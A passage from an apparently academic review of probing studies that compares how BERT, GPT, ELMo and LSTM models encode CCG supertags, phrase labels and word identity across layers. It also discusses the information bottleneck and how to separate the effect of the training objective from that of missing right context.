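| Share of gain by layer 2 | 76% | 59% |
| Share of gain by layer 5 | 93% | 94% |
| Best layer | 8 | 12 |
| Points lost between best layer and top | 1.46 | 0 |

So the claim that BERT is "earlier" holds only for layers 2 to 4. When networks differ in depth, the result also depends on whether one compares layers by number or by relative depth. BERT-large has made 53% of its gain by layer 2 but 75% by layer 4, which is at the same relative depth as layer 2 of BERT-base.

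The best layer is an even less stable summary for GPT. Layer 12 beats layer 7 by 0.08 points, or 44 of the 55,353 words in the CCGbank test section. Voita and Titov saw larger changes in ELMo's part-of-speech scores when they changed only the random seed. A safer summary is that GPT's supertag accuracy is roughly level from layer 5 upwards, staying within a 1.3-point range, while BERT's rises to a broad peak around layers 7 to 9 and then declines.

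Liu and colleagues also trained probes on a learned mixture of all layers. For supertags, the mixture improved on the best single layer by 0.11 points in BERT-base, 0.20 in BERT-large and 1.25 in GPT. Linear probes therefore seem to get somewhat different information about supertags from different layers of GPT, and cannot get all of it from any single layer.

The small improvement in BERT is weaker evidence, because combining layers can also make a probe harder to train. When Dalvi and colleagues concatenated all thirteen layers of BERT-base, the supertag probe scored 90.1%, lower than with layer 8 alone. The probe took 9,984 numbers per word as input and chose among 1,272 supertags, so it had to learn about 12.7 million weights from 150,000 examples.

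### Labels for larger phrases

A supertag describes how a word combines directly with other parts of the sentence. Liu and colleagues also tested labels that depend on the sentence's larger structure. For each word, the probe predicted the type of phrase that directly contains it (its parent in the Penn Treebank's tree), the phrase around that one (the grandparent) or the next one up (the great-grandparent). In "Anna reads the letters", the parent of "letters" is a noun phrase, its grandparent is the verb phrase "reads the letters", and its great-grandparent is the sentence. "Anna" has only a noun phrase and the sentence above it, so its great-grandparent label is "None".

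The next table compares the best layer, with its number in brackets, and the top layer.

| Label | BERT-base, best | BERT-base, top | GPT, best | GPT, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supertag | 93.67 (8) | 92.21 | 82.69 (12) | 82.69 |
| Parent | 95.70 (7) | 94.55 | 91.00 (8) | 90.89 |
| Grandparent | 81.04 (8) | 76.95 | 72.66 (8) | 69.14 |
| Great-grandparent | 66.66 (8) | 62.87 | 64.01 (8) | 58.74 |
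| Part of speech, newswire | 96.95 (6) | 96.09 | 93.82 (4, 5) | 92.18 |
| Part of speech, web text | 95.21 (8) | 93.86 | 91.28 (4) | 90.87 |

In GPT, great-grandparent accuracy falls from 64.01% at layer 8 to 58.74% at layer 12, while supertag accuracy rises over the same layers. Accuracy falls more for ancestors further up the tree. GPT loses 2% of its gain since layer 0 for parents, 21% for grandparents and 30% for great-grandparents. The losses follow the same order in BERT-base but differ less, at 10%, 16% and 18%.

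Liu and colleagues suggest a general reason why scores fall near the top layer. A vector has a fixed size, so the more of it a layer uses for the training objective, the less remains for other information. They could test this idea only on versions of ELMo, where the layers best suited to predicting words tended to do worst on the probing tasks. BERT's curves fit the idea well. GPT's curves fit it for larger phrases but not for supertags, even though the model uses its top layer directly to predict the next word. Specialising for the objective evidently does not affect all syntactic information equally.

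GPT comes closer to BERT-base on ancestor labels than on supertags. Its best gain over layer 0 is 50% of BERT-base's for supertags, 58% for parents, 65% for grandparents and 86% for great-grandparents. At layer 1, GPT is ahead on great-grandparents, by 53.28% to 50.93%. This is probably because a large phrase usually begins well before the word being labelled, so GPT has already processed its opening, whereas a supertag often depends on the words that follow.

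The probe may partly explain this near-equality. Great-grandparent labels are difficult for any linear probe, which limits how much higher a better model can score. On the original ELMo, a linear probe scored 67.50%, a probe with a hidden layer 78.80%, and a probe that could itself gather context from neighbouring words 84.96%. Some of the information was therefore in the individual word's vector but hard for a linear probe to extract, and some was missing from that vector.

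### The dip at layer 8

GPT's accuracy drops from 82.61% to 81.43% at layer 8 and recovers by layer 12. On a test section of 55,353 words, that is about 650 fewer words tagged correctly, too many to attribute to an unlucky choice of test sentences. The drop may reflect a change in how the network handles syntax, but the part-of-speech results give reason for caution about that interpretation.

On the English Web Treebank (EWT), GPT's part-of-speech accuracy falls from 91.28% at layer 4 to 86.50% at layer 7. It stays near that level, below layer 0's 87.44%, through layer 11, then rises to 90.87% at layer 12. Accuracy also drops to 85.27% at layer 2, although layers 1 and 3 both reach nearly 90%. BERT-base has no such drops on this corpus.

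Most of the part-of-speech information that the linear probe recovers from GPT's final layer must already have been in the word's vector at layer 11, in a form that the probe did not pick up there. The final layer can use only the vectors from layer 11, and the earlier words in a sentence rarely determine what the current word is.

The way the probes were trained may also have contributed to the dip. Liu and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and stopped training when three passes over the data brought no improvement. This rule could have stopped some probes too early if some layers' vectors were harder to learn from. Their tables give one score per layer, with no spread over repeated runs, so they do not show how stable the dip is.

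On newswire, the part-of-speech score drops at the same layer as the supertag score and by almost the same amount, from 93.25% at layer 7 to 92.10% at layer 8. Scores for all three ancestor labels peak at layer 8. If the dip is real, it affects labels closely tied to the individual word rather than syntax in general. Repeating the runs with several learning rates would take little compute and would test whether the dip is real.

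### Later models

These measurements date from 2019 and 2020, and the models have at most 340 million weights. Researchers have since examined much larger models layer by layer, but no one seems to have published a supertag probe of this kind on a current model. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax in transformer language models, collected up to July 2025. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in its database, and only 13% of the studies compare models that read in both directions with left-to-right models.

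Graichen and colleagues found that syntax was most often most readable in the middle layers in the 56 probing studies that report a location. They note that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" differently. BERT's supertag accuracy also peaks in the middle layers, but GPT's would be difficult to classify because it has no clear peak.

The broadest recent comparison, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, for a word's inflection (such as tense or number) and lemma (dictionary form) rather than its supertag. A linear probe identified inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at all layers of every model. Inflection is often visible in the word itself, as in "walked", so this result is weak evidence about syntax that a model has to work out from context.

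Their results on lemmas are more relevant to supertags. In both masked and left-to-right models, linear probes predicted the lemma less accurately from the higher layers. In one masked-style model, DeBERTa, accuracy fell from about 90% to 30%. Recognising the word also helps a probe predict its supertag, so BERT's decline on supertags may partly reflect this loss of lemma information. Conditional probing, which gives the probe the layer 0 vector at every layer, could separate this effect from a loss of syntactic information.

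Zhao and Penn (2024), in *Categorial Grammar Supertagging via Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2, a large left-to-right model, to write out a supertag for every word. With each sentence given once, the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights both did worse than an older tagger that used ELMo's vectors. With the sentence repeated five times in the input, the larger version, with more trainable weights, reached 96.64% accuracy. From the second copy on, the model can use words that come later in the sentence, because they already appeared in an earlier copy.

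Zhao and Penn also prompted GPT-4 for supertags with only five examples, and 53.2% of its answers were correct. That is below the accuracy of the GloVe probe, but the probe had learned CCGbank's labels from its training text. Neither the fine-tuning result nor the prompting result indicates which layers hold the information, because fine-tuning changes the network and prompting shows only its output.

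Average accuracy can also hide large differences between supertags. The parser in Higashi and Hirao's *大規模言語モデルを用いたシフト還元型 CCG構文解析* ("Shift-reduce CCG parsing with a large language model") was accurate on short supertags but far less accurate on long ones. Liu and colleagues report only overall accuracy for each layer, so their curves mainly reflect the common supertags and could look different for the rare, complex ones.

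### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Liu and colleagues attribute GPT's low scores mainly to its processing text in only one direction, which no other model in their comparison did. But GPT also differed from BERT in other ways, and they did not try to control for these.

The BERT models in the study distinguish capital letters, while GPT was trained only on lower-case text. This clearly harms GPT at recognising names, where its layer 0 score is 46.29, against 53.50 for BERT-base. GPT has no such handicap on supertags, where its layer 0 is slightly ahead, by 71.58% to 71.45%. Capitals may still help a model interpret the surrounding words, for instance by marking several words as one name, but casing is unlikely to explain much of the eleven-point gap.

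The training text is a more serious problem. BERT was trained on about four times as much text as GPT, and on Wikipedia as well as books, while the supertags come from newspaper articles. Quantity alone cannot explain the gap, because a six-layer transformer version of ELMo reached 92.82% with no more training text than GPT. However, that text was newswire, which is much closer to the test material than GPT's books. ELMo also combines the vectors of a left-to-right and a right-to-left model.

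The attention mask would lower GPT's score even if GPT and BERT had been trained on the same text, because it hides the later words that many supertags depend on. A low score may therefore reflect the missing words rather than how GPT processed the words it saw. Liu and colleagues left "a more systematic comparison of training regimes and model architectures" to others.

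## The same network trained on three objectives: what happens to supertag information

BERT and the first GPT model differ in too many ways for a comparison of their supertag curves to isolate the effect of the training objective. Voita and colleagues removed most of these differences by training three models with the same transformer design, English text and starting weights. One was trained to restore hidden words, one to predict the next word and one to translate. They then measured how well the token vectors at each layer reflected the current word, its neighbours and its supertag. Only the left-to-right model needs an attention mask that hides later words, so its results combine the effect of the objective with that of the missing right context.

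### One design, three tasks

The network has six layers with eight attention heads each, and its token vectors contain 512 numbers, so it is half as deep as BERT-base and two thirds as wide. A translation model of this type has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The two language models use only the encoder design, and Voita and colleagues examined only the encoder of the translation model, so the networks they compared all have the same design.

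Their main training data was 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences from WMT, a yearly translation competition. The translation model trained on the pairs, and the language models trained on the English sentences alone. The masked model's input was corrupted in the same way as BERT's, and it trained for a million steps because earlier work had found long training important for this objective. The other two trained until they converged. The conditions are close but not identical, since the number of training steps differed and the translation model also trained on German sentences.

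Voita and colleagues got the same findings when they repeated the work with new starting weights and with English–French data, using between 2.5 million and 38 million sentence pairs. The largest dataset was about fifteen times the size of the smallest, whereas BERT had only about four times as much training text as GPT. The amount of text is therefore unlikely to determine which kinds of information rise or fall towards the top layers, although it could still affect how high the scores are.

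The two language models predict words from their top vectors, whereas the translation encoder passes its top vectors to a decoder. To translate "Anna reads the letters" as "Anna liest die Briefe", the decoder uses the vectors of all four English words.

### How well a vector identifies its word

Voita and colleagues first estimated the mutual information between a token's vector and the token itself. Such an estimate needs countable categories, but token vectors are lists of continuous numbers that almost never repeat. Earlier work had sorted each neuron's value into bins, in networks with at most twelve neurons per layer. With 512 numbers per vector, practically every vector would have its own combination of bins.

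At each layer of each model, the researchers collected the vectors of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped nearby vectors into 10,000 clusters. They then replaced each vector with its cluster number and estimated, in bits, how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the token.

Suppose the data contained only "is" and "was", equally often, so that the uncertainty about the word was 1 bit. If each cluster held only one of the words, knowing the cluster would identify the word, and the information would be 1 bit. If each cluster held a three-to-one mixture, 0.81 bits of uncertainty would remain, and the information would be 0.19 bits. The measure therefore falls when the vectors of different words move into the same regions. An average of ten clusters per word is enough to keep the words apart and still separate several uses of each.

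In the left-to-right model, this information falls steadily from the bottom layer to the top. It falls much less in the translation model. The masked model first loses information about the word, then regains it in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

For this measurement, the masked model's input sentences were undamaged, so they already contained the word it had to output. A second measurement used damaged sentences and only those positions where a random word had replaced the original. If "apple" replaces "reads" in the example, the input is "Anna apple the letters" and the model must still output "reads". From lower to higher layers, information about "apple" falls and information about "reads" rises. The model can infer "reads" only from the rest of the sentence, so the upper layers are predicting it. In the left-to-right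 model, information about the current word likewise falls while information about the next word rises.

A two-dimensional map of the vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" shows how the objectives differ. In the left-to-right and translation models, the four words become more mixed in the higher layers. In the masked model, the hidden occurrences form a separate group at the first layer, then separate in higher layers according to which word is hidden.

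The researchers confirmed the result without using clusters. They chose 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent. For each word, they collected 1,000 occurrences and added 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar input embeddings, such as "are" and "was" for "is". They then checked how often the nearest neighbours of a word's vector belonged to the same word. Random neighbours would do so 10% of the time. The curves look very similar to those for mutual information.

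### Lost, or harder to find

Both measures depend on distances between vectors, and distances can change without any loss of information. Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for "is" and −1 for "was", and the second varies between −10 and 10 with the topic of the sentence. A vector's nearest neighbours will mostly share its topic but will often represent the other word. A linear probe can still identify the word every time by using only the first number.

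Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found such a gap in BERT-base. For each token vector in 408 examples, they looked for the nearest input embedding in the same example. This usually found the right token up to layer 4, after which the success rate fell roughly linearly. When they first trained a linear map from a layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, the lookup found most of the tokens it had previously missed and succeeded for 93% of tokens even at the last layer. The task was easier than identifying a word from the whole vocabulary, because an example had only 58 tokens on average and the input embeddings also encode position.

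A vector can evidently absorb a great deal of context and still identify its word. Brunner and colleagues estimated how strongly each input token affects a vector by calculating how much the vector changes when that input changes slightly. The vector's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total effect after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers its share was always the largest, but in the last two another token had a larger share 30% of the time.

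For left-to-right models, there is a mathematical reason to doubt that a word's identity is ever lost. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions that hold for GPT-2, two different texts never give the same set of last-layer vectors. If two texts differ only in their last word, the attention mask keeps that word from affecting any earlier vector, so the difference must lie in the last word's vector. Every word is the last word of the text up to that point, so its last-layer vector always determines which word it is, given the preceding words. The decline that Voita and colleagues measured must be in how easily a coarse method can find the word.

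The evidence for the recovery in the masked model is weaker than the evidence for the decline, because studies of larger masked models have not found a recovery. Brunner and colleagues report that tokens become gradually less identifiable with depth and mention no improvement in BERT's top layers. They find that the last layer is unusual, since a linear map trained on layer 11 works much worse on layer 12. They suspect that the cause is BERT's second training task, which uses only one special token's vector. Voita and colleagues trained their model without this task.

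*Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (Wang, Ding and Zou, 2025) tested how well a linear decoder could recover the input tokens from the layers of two later models. In RoBERTa-large, a masked model, recovery declined gradually from the first layer to the last. In OPT-2.7b, a left-to-right model, it rose sharply from the lowest layer, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probes gave a consistent result for RoBERTa, where most of the late drop in part-of-speech scores came from declining information about word identity.

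The late drop in OPT matches the six-layer model, so both methods indicate that the current word becomes harder to find in a left-to-right model's last layers. The results differ in the lower half of the network, where only OPT shows a rise. The lowest vectors come almost directly from the word's own embedding, so they already contain the word, and the rise must mostly show that the decoder can extract it more easily from the middle layers. The decoder, like the clusters, therefore measures how accessible the word is.

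The recovery may be missing from the larger models because of the form of the test. On undamaged text, a masked model can reproduce a visible word either by keeping it or by predicting it, and a linear decoder may find the kept copy at every layer, leaving nothing to recover. The measurement on randomly replaced words avoids this problem. Repeating it on BERT or RoBERTa would show whether they also predict the original word mainly in their top layers.

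### How much the vectors change between layers

Voita and colleagues also wanted a comparison unaffected by simple changes of format, so they used canonical correlation analysis. This method takes two sets of vectors for the same tokens, such as those at layers 3 and 4, and finds a weighted sum of the numbers in one set that correlates as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of the numbers in the other. It then finds further such pairs. A weighted average of the correlations gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The similarity is 1 if a linear transformation turns one set into the other, so rotating or stretching the vectors doesn't change it.

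On the tokens of 5,000 sentences, models trained on different objectives differed far more than models that differed only in their starting weights. The masked and translation models were closer to each other than either was to the left-to-right model. Voita and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: both models have access to the whole sentence, and both focus on the current word, which they must restore or translate.

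The change in word representations from one layer to the next shrinks steadily in the translation model but not in the two language models. This fits the idea that the language models' upper layers do a different kind of work from their lower ones. In the translation and left-to-right models, the representations of frequent words change more than those of rare words, though in the left-to-right model this difference fades near the top. In the upper layers of the masked model, the representations of rare words change more, as one would expect if those layers have to turn a general description of a missing word into a particular word.

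In another experiment, Voita and colleagues blocked all other tokens from drawing on one chosen token at one layer and measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed. Rare words had an extreme influence at every layer of the left-to-right model and at the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. Voita and colleagues suspected that training on text with random substitutes had made the masked model less reliant on unusual words before it processed their context. To test this, they retrained the left-to-right and translation models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, and the extreme influence disappeared. So at least one feature of masked models comes from the corrupted input, not from which word the model must predict.

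### Supertags of nearest neighbours

For the supertag test, Voita and colleagues used the same 100 words with 1,000 occurrences each, but this time they compared occurrences of one word only with one another. For each vector they found the closest others at the same layer and checked how many had the same supertag. For a word with N occurrences and k neighbours for each, the score is

(1 / Nk) × number of pairs (occurrence, neighbour) with the same supertag

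Word identity could help the probes of Liu and colleagues. Comparing a word only with itself removes that help, because every vector belongs to the same word and only the effect of the sentence can raise the score.

The starting level still depends on the word. If "reads" takes an object in 80% of its occurrences and none in the other 20%, two occurrences picked at random have the same supertag 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). At layer 0 the score should be close to this chance level, because a word's vectors differ only by position there. It can be slightly higher if position helps predict the supertag, as it does for "is", which begins a sentence mainly in questions. A curve's rise or fall from layer to layer is therefore much more informative than its height.

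In the masked model, the score falls in the higher layers. Information about the identity of the neighbouring words follows a similar pattern, rising until the second layer and then falling. The upper layers have to produce the current word, and all the vectors in the comparison belong to the same word, so the objective does not reward distinguishing "reads" with an object from "reads" without one.

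This agrees with the direction of the probing results for BERT-base, in which supertag accuracy declines after layer 8 of 12, though only by a point and a half. The neighbour score could fall much further in the same network because it depends on whatever contributes most to the distances, while a probe can pick out the few directions that matter for the label. Voita and colleagues plot their supertag results without a table of values, so the results are best used to establish the order of changes within each model.

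The labels are also less reliable than those in CCGbank. The sentences came from the translation data, which has no hand-made supertags, so an automatic tagger based on ELMo assigned the labels. Its mistakes should lower the agreement between neighbours at all layers, since the labels are the same at every layer, but they are unlikely to produce a rise followed by a fall.

### The left and right parts of a supertag

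Voita and colleagues consider the left-to-right model's result for whole supertags uninformative, because the model cannot see the words that follow. They therefore scored the part of the supertag that concerns the preceding words separately from the part that concerns the following words. The paper does not state the rule for splitting supertags, but in simple cases the slashes suggest it. The table leaves out the finer marks that CCGbank adds to S.

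| Word in its sentence | Supertag | Needed on the left | Needed on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeps" in "Anna sleeps" | `S\NP` | noun phrase | nothing |
| "reads" in "Anna reads the letters" | `(S\NP)/NP` | noun phrase | noun phrase |
| "is" in "Anna is happy" | `(S\NP)/(S\NP)` | noun phrase | predicate |
| "is" in "Is Anna happy?" | `(S/(S\NP))/NP` | nothing | noun phrase, then predicate |

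Counting backslashes would not always give the correct split. In the third row, the second backslash belongs to the description of "happy", which is on the right.

In the left-to-right model, nearest neighbours increasingly agree on the left part of the supertag through the lower layers. This agreement then falls while agreement on the right part grows. Similarly, the previous word becomes less important towards the top, as information about the next word forms.

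The vector for "reads" shows how this could happen. In the lower layers, attention can bring in information from "Anna", and the vector then reflects that the verb has its subject. At the top, the model has to give a high probability to words such as "the", "a" and "books", which is nearly the same as expecting a noun phrase, the right part of `(S\NP)/NP`. Knowing that "reads" has a subject no longer helps much in choosing among these words.

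The top layers can only encode a guess about whether an object follows, since the attention mask hides the later words. This uncertainty limits any method, but it lowers neighbour agreement more than probe accuracy. If an object follows "Anna reads" in 80% of cases, a probe that always predicts an object is right 80% of the time, while two occurrences with the same vector agree only 68% of the time. A low score for the right part of the supertag may therefore reflect real uncertainty about the rest of the sentence as well as poor use of the words already seen.

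The left part of a supertag can also depend on later words. In "inspired by a carving in the cornice", both of the phrases that "in" could modify precede it, but a reader may need "the cornice" to choose between them. The left-to-right model therefore lacks some of the information needed to predict the left part, too. For most verbs, the left part hardly varies, so a word such as "reads" contributes little to the left-part curve. Most of the change in that curve must come from words such as "in" and "is", whose left parts do vary.

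The split may also explain why supertag accuracy in GPT stays roughly level from layer 5 upwards, with no lasting decline like BERT's. If information about the left part fades while a guess about the right part improves, the two changes could cancel out in the accuracy for the whole supertag. Accuracy for the labels of larger phrases, which depend more on what has already been read, does decline in GPT between layer 8 and the top. That decline fits this explanation, but the models differ in size and training text. Training separate probes for the two parts at each layer of GPT would test the explanation directly.

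### Compression and prediction

Voita and colleagues explain all these curves with the information bottleneck, a theory that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999. For an input X and an output Y, the theory describes a good representation Z as one that keeps what matters for Y and drops the rest. In symbols, it makes

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X)

as large as possible, where β is the price of each bit that Z keeps about the input. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued in 2015 that the successive layers of a trained network move towards such a representation. The choice of Y then decides which details of the input a layer can drop. Voita, in *Methods for natural language processing*, a later thesis, puts the claim in general terms: the training objective defines the kinds of information that token vectors lose or acquire on the way up.

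A token vector has two functions, which complicates the theory. It must produce its token's output at the top layer and supply information to other tokens in the layers below. The vector of "reads" at layer 3 contributes to the prediction of "the", but layer 4 can also use it to compute the vector of "letters". In a language model the second function ends at the top layer, because no later layer uses those vectors. In the translation model the decoder uses all of the encoder's top vectors, and none of them has to predict an output for its own token. This would explain why the translation encoder keeps so much more information about its words, and why the top vectors of a word are still visibly ordered by position.

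The account helps explain two earlier findings on recurrent networks. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that untrained networks identified words better than trained ones, as expected if training makes a network discard input. In the same year, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer found that constituent labels became easier to predict up to a certain layer of a language model and then harder, while in a translation encoder they kept getting easier to predict up to the top layer. Voita and colleagues do not discuss the supertag curve of their translation model, so Blevins and colleagues provide more direct evidence of how training on translation affects syntactic information.

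However, the theory does not fit if taken literally. Ordinary training rewards a language model for correct predictions and has no term corresponding to β, so nothing directly penalizes the model for keeping information about its input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* also cites a proof that a left-to-right model's top vectors, taken together, still determine the whole text. I(Z; X) is therefore as high at the top as at the bottom, and no compression in the strict sense has taken place. The theory still holds as a claim about usable information. Each objective makes the information it needs easy to extract, and other information becomes harder to extract because the objective does not reward keeping it accessible.

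The same point weakens a proof in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation* (Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues, 2025) that models with context from both sides preserve at least as much information about the input as models with context from one side. The proof represents a two-sided model as a set of left-to-right vectors together with a set of right-to-left vectors, and adding vectors to a set can never reduce its information about the input. But if the left-to-right vectors already determine the text, the right-to-left vectors add no information, and both models preserve the same amount.

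They estimate that the two-sided models hold more information, both about the input and about the correct answer on tasks such as judging sentiment. But the models differ in size and training data, and the researchers had trained them further on each task. Their method also adjusts the estimates with a formula that at first rewards information about the input and later information about the answer, so any shift from the first to the second is partly a result of the formula. Voita and colleagues' study is smaller but better tests the effect of the objective, because it holds the architecture and the English text fixed.

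The prediction half of the account has a different problem. In the six-layer model, information about the next word rises as information about the current word falls. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) used another estimate of mutual information on left-to-right models and found that information about the output peaks in the middle layers instead of rising steadily. The disagreement may come from the estimates. Voita and colleagues warn that mutual information is hard to estimate from limited samples of long vectors, which is why they turned to canonical correlation and nearest neighbours. Those methods support the finding that the upper layers shift towards representing the next word, but they do not show that every layer adds to the prediction.

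Voita and colleagues use the account to explain why masked models had been a better starting point for other language tasks. They argue that the upper layers of a left-to-right model represent neither the past nor the future well. Information about the current and earlier words fades because it is not needed for the next prediction, and information about later words is at best a guess. The first reason depends on the training objective, but the second would apply to any model with the same attention mask, whatever it was trained to predict.

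## Separating the effect of missing right context from the effect of the objective

Masked and left-to-right language models differ both in the words a token's vector can draw on and in the word that vector is used to predict. These two differences can be combined into four designs, but the standard models cover only two.

| | Must predict its own word | Must predict the next word |
|---|---|---|
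| Sees earlier words only | No standard model | GPT; the left-to-right model of Voita and colleagues |
| Sees words on both sides | BERT; the masked model of Voita and colleagues | Left-to-right models converted to two-sided attention; ELMo, in part |

BERT and GPT differ in both their training objective and their access to right context, so comparing them changes both factors at once. Isolating either factor requires a model that matches BERT on one and GPT on the other.

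The empty corner would hold a model like BERT but with GPT's attention mask. In "Anna reads the letters", a mask symbol would replace "reads", and the model would have to predict "reads" from the vector at that symbol, with only "Anna" as context. In the diagonally opposite corner, the model predicts "reads" from the vector at "Anna", which can also include information from "the letters". The trainers must hide "reads" here too, as they do for BERT.

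Some models don't fit the table well. The translation encoder uses context on both sides of a word but doesn't predict words from its own vectors, and XLNet predicts words in shuffled order. Masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden words over several rounds, can normally be grouped with BERT.

### Two next-word models side by side

The six-layer transformer version of ELMo that Liu and colleagues probed comes close to the bottom right corner. It combines two separately trained networks, one that reads left to right and predicts the next word, and one that reads right to left and predicts the previous word. At each layer, ELMo concatenates the two networks' vectors for a word. For "reads", one half draws on "Anna reads" and predicts "the", while the other draws on "reads the letters" and predicts "Anna". The combined vector covers the whole sentence, but neither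 half is used to predict "reads".

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supertag accuracy (%) | 73.06 | 91.66 | 92.68 | 92.82 | 91.86 | 91.06 | 90.19 |

ELMo's best layer is 0.85 points below BERT-base's best and 10.13 points above GPT's. ELMo does slightly better than BERT-base on labels for larger phrases, with 82.16% against 81.04% for grandparents and 68.06% against 66.66% for great-grandparents. Its supertag curve also peaks in the middle of the network and then declines. So a model can score high and peak in the middle layers without having to restore the current word.

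Liu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion from their tables, and ELMo is an imperfect test of it. Neither network ever combines the two contexts. The probe does that, by computing

softmax(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + b)

where h₁ comes from the left-to-right half and h₂ from the right-to-left half. For "reads", h₁ can raise the scores of supertags that need a subject on the left, and h₂ those of supertags that need an object on the right. The sum then favours `(S\NP)/NP`. This works well when the two sides of a supertag are independent. It works less well for "in" in "a carving in the cornice", where the right choice depends on how the earlier and later words fit together.

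ELMo's accuracy falls by 2.6 points between layer 3 and the top, whereas GPT's stays roughly level, even though both models predict neighbouring words from their top layers. In GPT, as suggested earlier, increasing information about the next word may offset the loss of information about earlier words. In ELMo, the right-to-left half has already processed "the letters", so the left-to-right half's prediction adds little, and only the loss of information about earlier words affects the score. Probing the two halves of ELMo separately would test this explanation.

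The gain from mixing layers may reflect an effect of the objective. A learned mixture of ELMo's layers scores 93.66%, 0.84 points above its best single layer and almost as high as BERT-base's mixture. GPT also gained more from mixing than the two BERT models, so the next-word transformers seem to spread supertag information over more layers than the masked ones. Four models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this.

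Some of ELMo's ten-point lead over GPT may also come from its newswire training text, which is closer to CCGbank than GPT's books are.

### The same text, with and without the words to the right

The earlier paper *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) avoids this difference in training text, but it uses another kind of network, the LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It compares a left-to-right model with 1,000 numbers per vector to a pair of models, one left-to-right and one right-to-left, whose 500-number vectors are joined, as in ELMo. Both versions learned from the same news text, and the probe received vectors of the same length. The table gives supertag accuracy at the better of the two layers.

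| Training sentences | Left-to-right only (%) | Both directions joined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83.5 | 92.5 |
| 5 million | 84.0 | 92.6 |
| 15 million | 84.9 | 93.1 |
| 63 million | 84.9 | 93.1 |

Joining the two directions added between eight and nine points on supertags, while 63 times as much text added 1.4 points to the left-to-right model and 0.6 to the joined one. The left-to-right model scored far lower on supertags even though it was better at predicting words. With the most text, its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing among, was 66.5, against about 77 for each of the smaller networks in the joined model. On part of speech, which depends less on later words, the joined model led by only 1.5 points.

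If transformers lose a similar amount, missing right context would account for most of the 11-point gap between GPT and BERT-base. This estimate extrapolates from older networks and from a probe with a hidden layer, which can extract more than the linear probe of Liu and colleagues. But the comparison is the most direct evidence available, because it keeps the text, the type of network and the kind of prediction the same. It provides little evidence about layer profiles, since the two layers of each model scored within half a point of each other at every amount of text.

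Zhang and Bowman also probed an untrained bidirectional LSTM with random weights. It reached 85.4% on supertags, slightly more than the best left-to-right model. Random weights contain no knowledge of English, but they pass on some information about the neighbouring words, and the probe could learn which combinations of words go with which supertags. When Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network fell to 62.0%, while the left-to-right model fell only to 76.2%.

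High accuracy can therefore come partly from access to the words to the right. MDL compression, which is higher when a probe does well with few labels, is a better guide to what the model learned in training. The missing words still matter on this stricter test, where the joined model reached 83.9%, nearly eight points above the left-to-right model.

### When the probe sees both words of a pair

Another way to reduce GPT's handicap is to choose a task in which the missing words matter less. Liu and colleagues gave a linear probe the vectors of two words and their elementwise product, and used it to predict whether the first word was the head of the second, meaning the word that the second depends on. In the example, "reads" is the head of "letters". For every true pair, they made a false one by replacing the head with another word from the sentence, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In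 a separate task, they gave the probe only true pairs and used it to predict the dependency label.

In GPT, the vector of the later word in a pair can draw on the earlier word and everything between them, but not on words that follow the pair. The vector of "letters" can therefore encode that it is the object of "reads", even though the vector of "reads" cannot. The next table gives each model's best score, with the layer in brackets, and compares the models' error rates.

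| Task | GPT (%) | BERT-base (%) | GPT's errors per BERT error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supertag of one word | 82.69 (12) | 93.67 (8) | 2.7 |
| Is this word the head? | 87.00 (9) | 88.76 (9) | 1.2 |
| Which relation is it? | 94.16 (8) | 95.90 (8) | 1.4 |

The gap shrinks from eleven points to less than two, and the curves become similar in shape. On the head task, both models improve up to layer 9 and then decline, GPT by 1.9 points and BERT-base by 2.8. GPT gains slightly more over its layer 0 than BERT-base does, 6.2 points compared with 5.8.

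These results suggest that GPT represents the relations between words it has already processed almost as readably as BERT does, and at about the same depth. If so, GPT's supertag curve is low and flat mainly because its representation of each word contains no information from later words. Liu and colleagues did not make this comparison, and the head task is a fairly crude measure.

At layer 0, the probe already scores 80.80% for GPT and 83.00% for BERT-base, which leaves little room for the models to differ. Word identity and position evidently settle many cases, perhaps because heads tend to be near their dependents while a random word may be anywhere. The probe itself may also limit scores, since even BERT-large reaches only 89.62%. Error ratios partly correct for this compression, and the gap is still much smaller than for supertags. A stronger test would use harder false pairs, such as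 a word and a nearby verb that is not its head, and would score head-first and head-last pairs separately.

### Giving a left-to-right model the missing words

The comparisons so far involve different networks, but researchers can also change the context available to a single trained network. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) converts left-to-right models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights into models that use context on both sides. The aim was to produce better vectors for search and similar uses, but the method also puts a model in the bottom right cell of the table.

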